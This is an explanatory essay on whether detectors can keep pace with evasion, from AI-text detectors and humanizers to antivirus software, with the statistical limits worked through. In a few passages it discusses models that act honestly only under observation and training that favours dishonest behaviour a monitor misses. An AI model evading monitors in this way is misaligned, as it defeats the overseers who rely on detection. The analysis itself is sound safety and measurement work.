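# Which AI safety strategies assume that detection keeps pace with evasion

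## What a detector does and why many expect it to lose

Many proposed AI safety measures depend on telling a bad case from an innocent one. A teacher has to tell a machine's essay from a student's. A company that runs a chatbot has to tell a request for help with a weapon from an ordinary chemistry question, and a developer testing a new model has to tell whether it is honest or only behaves well under observation. A detector is a procedure that takes in a text, a request, a transcript or a record of a model's internal activity, and either flags it as a bad case or lets it pass. Evasion means producing a bad case in a form that the detector lets pass. According to a common argument, evaders will win in the long run because they can learn to avoid whatever a detector can learn to spot. If the argument is right, any safety plan that depends on a detector will eventually stop working.

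### Scores, thresholds and error rates

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an everyday case in which a biology undergraduate hands in a fluent, orderly essay, the instructor pastes it into an AI-text detector, and the result is "98% AI-generated". That figure could be the probability that a machine wrote the essay, as most readers would assume, but it could also be a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a rank within some reference collection. Before acting on it, the instructor needs to know how often the detector errs, and in which direction.

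The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag a case when the score passes a threshold that somebody chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more innocent ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so practically every flag had to be a mistake. At strict settings, both detectors made very few mistakes. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" label also counted as a flag and the required confidence was lower.

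To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many bad cases when the false positive rate must be low. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches only half of the bad cases, and at 0.1% it catches about 22%.

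Such low false positive rates matter because of the base rate, which is how common the bad case is among everything the detector checks. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, applied to two imaginary populations of 10,000 essays.

| Share written by AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
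| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | about 16% |
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |

The detector is the same in both rows. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is machine-written by the ratio of TPR to FPR, here 95/5, or 19. Odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 19 to 99, so a flagged essay is still more likely to be human-written. For a flag to be right 95% of the time in the population with few AI essays, the FPR would have to fall from 5% to roughly 0.05%, or one false accusation per 2,000 human essays, while the TPR stayed at 95%.

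Computer security faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the main limit on systems that monitor networks for break-ins, contrary to what people in the field had assumed. Requests for help with a weapon are presumably also a tiny fraction of what people type into a chatbot, so false alarms should be at least as serious a problem there.

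### The argument in four premises

All of these errors occur even when nobody is trying to evade detection, and pessimists expect detectors to do worse when somebody is. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a "no-win" arms race between AI text and AI detectors and predicts that "the defensive AI will never achieve supremacy". One of its examples is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were machine-written. The magazine has since reopened and reports that it can separate human stories from machine-written ones well enough, but the essay says nobody knows how long that will last.

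In that form the prediction is hard to test. It gets easier once one spells out what it assumes:

1. **Resemblance.** The bad case can come to look like the innocent one and still do its work.
2. **Feedback.** The evader learns from the detector's verdicts.
3. **Low cost.** Evading costs the evader little.
4. **Last move.** The evader acts after the detector is in place, and can adapt to every new version of it.

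Suppose that all four hold. The evader tries a version, sees the verdict, changes something and tries again. Attempts are cheap, so there is no reason to stop before one passes, and resemblance means that there is one to find. The defender can lower the threshold or retrain the detector. But the version that now passes looks like innocent material, so a detector that catches it will also flag the innocent material it looks like, and after each retraining the evader gets another turn. The process ends when the TPR is no higher than the FPR. At that point a flag carries no information at all. (Resemblance has an exact measure, the total variation distance, which puts a ceiling on the accuracy of every possible detector.)

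The argument needs all of its premises, and theorists have examined low cost most closely. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets up a game between a "Jury", which publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who reads it and may then alter his input at a cost. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 units to the Contestant, so he makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The Contestant has perfect feedback and the last move, but the Jury can still do well. For a broad family of cost functions, in which the cost depends in a simple way on the original and altered inputs, the paper gives an efficient method for finding a classifier with accuracy arbitrarily close to the best achievable against such an opponent. That best may still be poor if changes cost almost nothing. For cost functions in general, the paper proves that even getting near the best is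 computationally intractable, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

A stricter detector can beat evasion and still make things harder for the innocent, as a small example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows. Candidates who truly score 50 or more deserve to pass, and a pass mark of 50 sorts them perfectly if nobody games the test. If candidates can raise their scores by up to two points through gaming, a pass mark of 52 restores perfect accuracy, because a candidate at 50 can reach it but a candidate just below 50 cannot. However, deserving candidates who truly score below 52 now have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to pass.

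Evasion is also hard when it means removing a feature that the bad case depends on. A spammer who deletes the link to a malicious site gets past the filter, but the message no longer leads anyone to the site. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers did only a little gaming, and even when its assumptions about how hard features are to change were somewhat wrong.

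Hardt and colleagues think keeping a detector secret is fragile protection, since details leak and an outsider can often work out the rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models the second route, in which an evader never sees the classifier and has to estimate it from examples. How much feedback the evader gets depends on how many verdicts it can observe, which a defender can often limit.

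The evader also has the last move only in some settings. A university can recheck a filed essay next year with a better detector, and the essay can no longer be changed to evade it. But a later detector can't take back an answer that a chatbot has already given to the wrong person.

### Who or what is evading

How well the premises hold depends on the evader, and there are three kinds to consider. The first is a person disguising a text, such as a student who runs a chatbot's draft through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors miss it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a growing market for these programs and the unfair result that people who use AI in permitted ways, to polish or translate their own ideas, risk being flagged, while a cheat who uses a humanizer may not be. The premises seem strong for this kind of evader because the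 text only has to read well, the student can often test it on a public detector beforehand, and a failed attempt in private has almost no consequences.

A person attacking a safeguard has a harder job. This evader wants help that a model should refuse, and looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give it anyway. The request has to look innocent, and the answer has to be correct and usable. The company also sees the attempts and can close the account, so the attacker risks losing access while learning which inputs work.

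The remaining evader is a model that learns to evade through training, which can happen without anyone intending it. Training repeatedly adjusts a model toward whatever behavior scores well. If a detector's verdict is part of the score, training favors behavior that the detector doesn't flag. This includes both honest behavior and dishonest behavior that the detector misses, and the two score equally well.

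The developer controls this model's training but has no comparable control over the student or the attacker. The developer can keep a detector's verdicts out of the training score and use the detector only for checking afterwards, which removes the direct feedback. But this separation is easy to spoil. A developer who discards each model that fails the check and trains new ones until one passes is still using the verdicts to select a model.

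### The precedent of computer viruses

An earlier case against detectors, made about antivirus software, rests on a mathematical proof. The computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Then someone can write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector clears it, and stays harmless if the detector flags it. Either way the verdict is wrong, so the perfect detector cannot exist. In terms of the four premises, Cohen's imaginary program has perfect feedback and the last move because it contains the detector.

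Cohen still saw a use for detection. Some scheme can catch any given virus, but a virus can also be written to beat any given scheme, so he expected a shifting balance between the two. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch a large number of viruses, for instance by reporting any program that makes unusually many risky requests. An author who knows the threshold can keep a virus below it, but the virus then has to spread slowly, which Cohen counted as a gain.

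Cohen proved that no virus detector can be right about every possible program. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) points out that this leaves room for a detector that is right about nearly all the programs people actually encounter. It also leaves room for measures that do not sort programs at all, such as running a suspicious one on a throwaway copy of the files. Only measurement can settle whether an imperfect detector helps.

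The measurements mostly favor antivirus software. Microsoft's *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013) compared machines with and without up-to-date protection, using data from more than a billion computers. Microsoft makes such software, and people who let it lapse may be careless in other ways, so the true effect could well be smaller. Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?*, using data up to the first half of 2014, found that machines with expired antivirus software were four times as likely to be infected as machines with current software, and hardly better off than machines with none. Detectors lose most of their value when they stop changing, as the pessimists would predict, but they seem to keep it as long as they are updated.

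Antivirus software can do worse in everyday use than laboratory tests suggest. In *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (2018), Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues gave 50 people monitored laptops and followed them for four months. The antivirus product caught 95 threats and missed 20, a true positive rate of 83%, while commercial laboratories had measured 98% or 99% for the same product over the same period. The product's maker, Trend Micro, helped fund the study, which makes the low figure more credible.

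SE Labs' more recent *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) covers 11 home products, each tested against 100 attacks. The products stopped between 90 and 100 of them, and eight raised no false alarms. Seven products stopped all 75 attacks that used malware then circulating in public, and the worst missed five. The other 25 attacks were targeted and accounted for about 70% of the failures, with one product missing ten. SE Labs says targeted attacks are difficult to stop because the attacker combines ordinary tools and plausible requests that each look harmless alone, and a product that blocked them all would make normal work impossible. This is an example of the resemblance premise. The test probably understates the problem, since SE Labs used well-known techniques and wrote no new malware to evade particular products.

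How reassuring these results are depends on how much harm a single miss can do. Most of the threats the product missed in the laptop study were unwanted toolbars and adware, and a TPR of 83% is useful against those. SE Labs notes that one successful targeted attack is enough to breach an organization. A detector meant to catch a model that could do serious damage on its first undetected attempt would likewise have to avoid even a single miss.

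## The mathematical limits on telling two sources apart

The total variation distance (TV) is a standard statistical measure of how much two sources differ. Suppose the sources are human writers and an AI, and each produces any given text with some probability. For any set of texts, such as all those that contain a semicolon, we can compare how often each source's texts fall in the set. TV is the largest gap that any set can produce. If AI texts fall in some set 55% of the time and human texts 45% of the time, and no other set gives a wider gap, TV is 0.1. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

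TV can also be calculated from the overlap between the two sources. The overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of each text's two probabilities, and TV is 1 minus that sum. Schnell uses this form to work out the lowest error rate any detector can achieve when half the texts are human and half are AI. Even a detector that had the exact probabilities for both sources and always picked the likelier one would be wrong in (1 − TV)/2 of cases. With a TV of 0.1, that is 45% of the time.

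### From distance to error rates

Three steps lead from TV to a limit on every detector:

1. At a fixed threshold, a detector splits all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes.
2. The TPR is the probability that the AI lottery lands in the flagged set, and the FPR is the probability that the human lottery does.
3. TPR − FPR is therefore the gap between the lotteries on one particular set. TV is the widest gap on any set, so TPR − FPR cannot be larger.

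Hence TPR ≤ FPR + TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this inequality into a limit on the AUROC. If one plots the TPR against the FPR for every threshold, the AUROC is the area under the curve, inside a square with sides of length 1. The inequality keeps the curve below a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it meets the top of the square. This rules out a triangle in the upper left corner, with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle from the square gives the limit:

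AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.595, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 11% of AI texts. A school can catch 90% of AI essays at the same false positive rate only if the TV is at least 0.89, which means the distributions of human and AI essays overlap by at most 11%.

The derivation doesn't depend on any property of language, so the limit also applies to telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or transcripts of deceptive models from those of honest ones. It holds even when no one is trying to evade detection. If the total variation distance between the two sources is 0, a detector's true positive rate cannot exceed its false positive rate. Pessimists expected the arms race between detection and evasion to end at this point.

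Even the best possible detector may fall short of these ceilings. Suppose the two sources differ only in how often they use one phrase, which appears in 55% of AI passages and 45% of human passages. TV is then 0.1, but the best AUROC is 0.55. To keep its false positive rate down to 1%, a detector could flag only a small, randomly chosen share of the passages containing the phrase, and it would catch only about 1.2% of AI passages.

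A detector can reach the ceilings if the differences between the sources are rare but conclusive. Suppose that 10% of AI passages contain something no human would write, 10% of human passages contain something no AI would write, and the rest are alike. TV is again 0.1, but now the best detector has an AUROC of 0.595 and catches 11% of AI passages at a false positive rate of 1%. Sadasivan and colleagues constructed such a pair to show that nobody can lower their limit for sources in general.

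### What more text can do

With a TV of 0.1, detection from a single passage looks hopeless. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detectors often see more than one passage. Someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot, for example, can read hundreds of its posts. If all the posts come independently from the same source, the relevant TV is the distance between whole collections of posts. This distance approaches 1 exponentially in the number of posts, so long as the two sources differ at all.

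For example, a detector can count how many passages in a collection contain the common phrase and guess "AI" if more than half do. The table compares this method's accuracy with what a detector could achieve using the rare giveaways, when half of the collections are human and half are AI.

| Passages from one source | Accuracy with the common phrase | Accuracy with the rare giveaways |
|---|---|---|
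| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 30 | 71% | 98% |
| 100 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A detector needs more text to achieve lower error rates. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector using the common phrase catches about 38% of AI sources with 100 passages from each source and about 95% with 400.

The limit from Sadasivan and colleagues still holds here, but it must be calculated using the total variation distance for whatever the detector receives. Both results are correct, and the practical disagreement is about how much text from a single source a detector is likely to receive.

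Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments, mainly on news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs, and AI continuations of their opening words. Longer texts were easier to classify. The AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 on short texts to around 0.9 on long ones. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to classify.

Two of their other figures call for more caution. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so the pairing may have helped in some other way, perhaps by creating more training examples. They also estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.97 when a detector uses six-word sequences instead of single words.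 But most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of 500 passages, so even two collections of human text would look very different by this measure.

### How many passages a detector needs

Chakraborty and colleagues also state a theorem that a detector requires on the order of 1/TV² passages to reach a given AUROC, but their proof shows only that this many are enough. The proof uses a detector that counts how many of the n passages fall into the set of texts on which the two sources differ most, with a threshold halfway between the counts expected from each source. For either source, the chance that the count falls on the wrong side of the threshold is at most e^(−n·TV²/2), which becomes small once n is well above 1/TV². Another method can need far fewer passages, as the rare giveaways show.

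The number of samples needed to tell two sources apart depends on their Hellinger divergence, H². This is the sum, over all texts, of the squared difference between the square roots of each text's probabilities under the two sources. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) restates the classical result that the number is 1/H², up to a constant factor, and gives the relation TV² ≤ H² ≤ 2TV. Distinguishing the hardest pairs of sources therefore takes on the order of 1/TV² samples, while the easiest pairs take only about 1/TV. The common phrase is close to the hard end, with an H² of about 0.01, and the giveaways are at the easy end, with an H² of 0.2. At a TV of 0.01, the easiest pairs would take hundreds of samples and the hardest would take tens of thousands.

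These results treat false alarms and misses as equally bad. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) extended them to cases where one kind of error must be much rarer than the other, such as when falsely accusing someone is worse than missing a cheat.

The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues also contains a smaller mistake. They assume that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, but in the common-phrase example it reaches only 0.55, and the ceiling is 0.595. Correcting this raises the number of passages in their proof by less than a factor of two.

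### Where the assumptions give way

The optimistic result holds only if the samples are independent and all come from one source, and if neither source has changed since the detector was built. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in the same document depend on each other, and that a teacher cannot ask a student to write many essays for one assignment. A hundred copies of one passage give a detector no more evidence than a single copy. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers passages that are related within groups, such as topics. Detection remains possible but takes more passages, and the number of extra passages grows with group size and the strength of the dependence.

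For text from a known model, independence may matter less. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that as a model's text grows, the average surprise of its words, measured by the model's own probabilities, approaches the model's average uncertainty at each step. Long texts from the model therefore belong to a "typical set", which contains a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts. This could help a detector that has access to the model's probabilities. However, human texts are also a small share of all grammatical texts, and the theorem does not show how many of them fall into the same set.

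Mixing human and AI posts in one account weakens the evidence. If a fraction w of the posts come from an AI and the rest are human, the TV between that account and a human one is w times what it would be if the AI wrote every post. In the common-phrase example, making half the posts human lowers TV from 0.1 to 0.05, and the detector needs about four times as many posts. For a single essay, it can be unclear what should count as AI-written. Schnell describes a writer who accepts an AI's outline but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument and then rebuilds an AI draft paragraph by paragraph. Error rates have no definite meaning until someone decides which of these counts as AI-written.

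A change in the sources can do more damage than mixing, because extra text no longer helps. Suppose the common phrase catches on among human writers, and the share of their passages containing it rises from 45% to 51%. A detector that still guesses "AI" whenever more than half the passages contain the phrase will be wrong about human writers more often as it reads more of their work. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved a general version of this for tests designed to tolerate a certain amount of contamination, meaning a difference between the real sources and the assumed ones. For some pairs of sources, slightly underestimating the contamination makes the test no better than guessing, however many samples it gets. Slightly overestimating it can greatly increase the number of samples needed. These are constructed worst cases, and a small enough amount of contamination leaves the required number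 of samples roughly unchanged.

Schnell doubts that there is a single distribution of human text. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language all write from different distributions, and an AI's distribution depends on its version, its instructions and any later editing. A general-purpose detector has to separate every plausible human source from every plausible AI source, so the closest pair of sources matters more than the average pair.

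The inequality also applies to each group of writers separately, so a detector can falsely accuse some groups more often than others. If it catches 90% of a model's texts, and the TV between the model's texts and a particular group's is 0.3, it must flag at least 60% of what that group writes. Its false positive rate across all writers could still be low if the group is small.

### Do better models write more like people?

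The pessimistic reading of the theorem requires TV to fall as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and offer two experiments in support. In the first, small neural networks learned an artificial language with sequences of three tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. The language was simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and TV was lower for larger networks. In the second, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. There are far too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the model grew. But grouping tokens can hide differences between sources and cannot create them, so the true TV may be much higher than these estimates and might not fall when they do.

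There is also a theoretical reason to expect AI and human text to converge. Developers pretrain language models to predict existing text and measure the models' errors by cross-entropy. Even a perfect model would make some errors because language is partly unpredictable. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) showed in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* that the gap between a model's cross-entropy and this minimum sets how fast a detector's errors can shrink as texts get longer. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of AI texts that the best detector misses falls roughly as e^(−n·gap), where n is the number of tokens. If a better model halves the gap, the detector needs texts about twice as long to do equally well. The calculation treats tokens as independent, and its extension to more realistic text assumes that the statistics of language stay constant over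 time.

Models are still getting better at prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The loss (cross-entropy) has fallen over time at both companies.

However, people rarely read text from a model that has only been pretrained. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. This stage rewards good answers, whether or not a person would have phrased them that way, and it tends to leave a recognizable style. A model can therefore predict human writing better than its predecessors and still write less like a human. Chakraborty and colleagues make the related point that a model that helps people with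 moderate English skills write better should produce text unlike their own.

An evader can make AI text more like human text. Sadasivan and colleagues note that someone could train a model to imitate a particular group of people. Falling loss suggests that such imitations will improve, but it is much weaker evidence about the text an ordinary assistant produces for a user who isn't trying to hide its origin. Because the resemblance depends partly on how much effort someone makes, the premise that AI text resembles human text depends partly on the premise that evasion takes little effort.

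### Evidence from images

Images allow a cleaner test because researchers can train a generator and a detector on the same data. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues did this in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) for 19 collections of images, from handwritten digits to photographs of food. They shrank or padded every image to 32 by 32 pixels, trained the same type of generator on each collection, and then trained six detectors to tell its output from real images. They measured each collection's complexity by how well a standard file format could compress it.

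Averaged over the six detectors, accuracy was highest for collections of medium complexity. It reached 98% for photographs of house numbers, compared with 76% for simple grayscale pictures of clothes and 85% for the food photographs. Aczel and colleagues explain that a generator can learn simple data almost perfectly, while its mistakes on very varied data are hard to tell from genuine variation. With data of medium complexity, the generator still makes systematic errors, and they stand out.

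The generator did less well against the strongest detector, a larger network pretrained on a big image collection and then adapted to the task. This detector's accuracy was between about 94% and 100% on every collection, and 99.9% on the food photographs. Variety in the images seems to have defeated mainly the weaker detectors. Simplicity helped the generator even against the strongest one, since that detector's lower scores came mostly from digits, letters and clothes. Higher resolution also helped detectors, and on a set of medical scans all of them became very accurate at 128 by 128 pixels.

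The word "unwinnable" in the title is based on a proof about a perfect generator. If generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common kind. TV is 0 in that case, and none of the trained generators came near it. But the detectors achieved their high accuracies under favorable conditions, because each was trained on output from the generator it would face and no generator adapted to evade detection.

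### Differences that no feasible test can find

Text is undetectable when the two sources nearly coincide, but it can also be undetectable when they differ greatly, if no detector could find the difference in a reasonable amount of time. Total variation distance (TV) does not account for this second case because it is defined over every possible set of texts, including sets that no practical program could recognize.

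Ordinary language models are an example. A model picks each word partly at random, usually with a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a short random number (the seed) into a long stream of random-looking numbers. With a 256-bit seed, a model can give at most about 10^77 different answers to a prompt. That is a tiny fraction of all reasonable answers, because a 300-token passage with only ten reasonable choices for each token could be written in 10^300 ways. A human is therefore extremely unlikely to write one of the answers the model can give, so the true total variation distance (TV) between human and model text is close to 1.

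Critics used this to argue that the AUROC theorem has no force, since it allows almost perfect detection when TV is near 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied by defining a computational version of TV, which counts only those sets that a program can recognize in polynomial time. Polynomial time, the usual formal meaning of "feasible", means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A detector that had to try 10^77 seeds would not qualify. They proved that the original limit still holds for feasible detectors, with a negligible correction, if one uses the TV that the model would have with true randomness. The proof assumes that good pseudorandom generators exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography.

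Two different sources are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Cryptographers have shown that if a computer can efficiently produce samples from both sources, collecting any feasible number of independent samples does not make such a test possible. The true total variation distance (TV) still approaches 1 as the samples accumulate, but no feasible detector can make use of it.

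Pseudorandomness alone does not make a model's text undetectable in this way, because the text can still have a style that an ordinary detector picks up. But cryptographic methods can deliberately hide a difference, and an impossibility theorem for filters on chatbot requests builds on this. The difference need not be hidden from everyone. Someone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can rerun the generator and recognize its text, and some watermarks similarly let a developer recognize text that others cannot.

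## Detecting AI-written text

The theory leaves open how much human and AI texts differ, so researchers have tested detectors on texts of known origin. In 2025 and 2026, the best detectors made very few mistakes on text straight from a model, but did much worse when somebody had altered it. When a person and an AI had written a text together, the correct label was often unclear.

### Predictability and trained classifiers

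Older detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the average of these probabilities on a logarithmic scale yields the text's perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. AI text tends to consist of words that language models rate as likely, so a low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

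Later methods refine this idea. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes how DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how far its probability drops. AI text tends to sit at a local peak, where almost any change makes it less likely. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another model, which corrects for subjects that are surprising in themselves. None of these methods needs training examples, so in principle they work on a new model as soon as it is released.

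In practice, predictability is a poor guide to who wrote a text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service. The four detectors that use simple predictability statistics flagged 99.8% to 100% of the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which were almost certainly free of AI text. Binoculars flagged almost none of them, but a detector can do that by hardly ever flagging anything. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, found that Binoculars at its official threshold also missed nearly all the AI text in their trial data.

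Newer models may even have reversed the signal. Wang and colleagues had two 2026 models reword 38 passages of US government prose in a stereotypically AI-like style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, scored AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. They tended to rate the reworded passages as more human than the human originals. Wang and colleagues do not know why, but the later training that gives AI assistants their recognizable style may be part of the reason.

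A trained classifier can learn whatever style a model happens to have. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) explains how the developer of one commercial detector builds it:

1. For each human text in the training set, a language model writes a "mirror" that closely matches its content, so that the classifier cannot rely on subject matter.
2. The classifier trains on both and soon gets most examples right, because most are easy.
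3. The developer runs it on a much larger pool of human texts and collects the ones it wrongly flags.
4. Language models write mirrors of those texts, and the classifier trains again with the difficult pairs included.

The third step is meant to reduce false positives. Generating mirrors for the whole pool would take far too many resources, so the developer generates them only for the texts that cause mistakes.

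*TSM-Bench* (2026) compared trained classifiers with methods that need no training on Wikipedia editing tasks, such as writing an introduction or continuing a paragraph. The classifiers averaged between 80% and 92% accuracy, while the other methods averaged at most 65%. The classifiers' advantage depends on regular updates. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) found that trained classifiers do better on familiar kinds of text, but that every type of detector gets worse on unfamiliar ones.

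### Accuracy on unaltered text

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open classifier trained on GPT-2 output. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, in six genres ranging from Amazon reviews averaging 80 words to novel excerpts averaging 967. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage.

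They also proposed a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate an institution will accept. The institution sets each detector's threshold to catch as much AI text as possible within that cap, which allows a fair comparison between detectors whose scores mean different things. In the table, the first two columns of figures use the threshold that worked best for each detector and genre, and the last two use policy caps.

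| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed, cap of 0.5% | AI text missed, cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's 100% miss rate comes from the way it scores text, not from a collapse in detection. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages must have had very high scores. The detector could get that rate below 0.5% only by flagging nothing, which meant missing all the AI-written text.

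These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. Pangram still did well at that threshold, missing between 1% and 3% of each model's passages and flagging none of the 1,992 human passages. But a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.15% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them, so a test of this size can't establish a rate as low as the 0.05% needed in the earlier example with few AI essays.

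Very short texts were harder to classify, as the sample-size argument predicts. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages.

The human passages came from public collections, which a detector's developer could have used for training. Admissions essays are private, so they make a better test. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's program, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero at its strictest setting flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays, and Pangram flagged at most 0.1%. Because each applicant submitted several essays, more applicants had at least one false flag, on average 0.8% with GPTZero and 0.3% with Pangram. Counting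 Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as flags would raise its share to between 6% and 12% of applicants.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors against newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages by 99 published authors. Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Of 297 passages that models wrote from short, plain requests, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. Models had improved a great deal since the tests by Jabarian and Imas, but their ordinary output had not become harder to detect.

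### Non-native writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, includes an experiment that points to vocabulary as a cause. False flags became rarer when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and more common when it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, and many detectors of the time relied on predictability. The detection company Turnitin replied that its product showed a significant gap only on texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which raises a similar concern about autistic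 writers.

The 2023 result does not seem to hold for the best current detectors. The admissions study found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or among those who had taken an English test. However, these were applicants to a selective program, and weaker writers might be falsely flagged more often.

Many free detectors still misclassify non-native writing very often, but the language may not be the main reason. Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with a version revised by a native-speaking editor. The worst detectors flagged nearly every original and nearly every edited version, so they seem to misclassify academic prose in general. Among the other detectors, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% after editing, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%.

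### Imitation and rewriting

All these results concern text that nobody had tried to disguise. Epoch AI also had models imitate particular authors' styles, and the detectors then missed 10% to 18% of passages. They missed only 1% to 5% in fiction but 24% to 29% in scientific writing, perhaps because its strict conventions leave less room for the habits that distinguish a model's writing from a person's. The resemblance premise therefore holds much better for fiction than for scientific writing.

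Humanizer programs can weaken detection far more. When Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through one, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and the model, while Pangram missed at most 5%. A 2026 test with a different humanizer had the opposite result, so Pangram's performance here doesn't show that a good enough classifier is safe from rewriting.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used 642 published abstracts, each with three AI versions that ranged from an edit of the original to a new abstract based on the article. Pangram initially missed fewer than 3% of the entirely new abstracts, and GPTZero missed about 15%. After the researchers ran all 2,568 passages, including the originals, through a humanizer, both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI versions.

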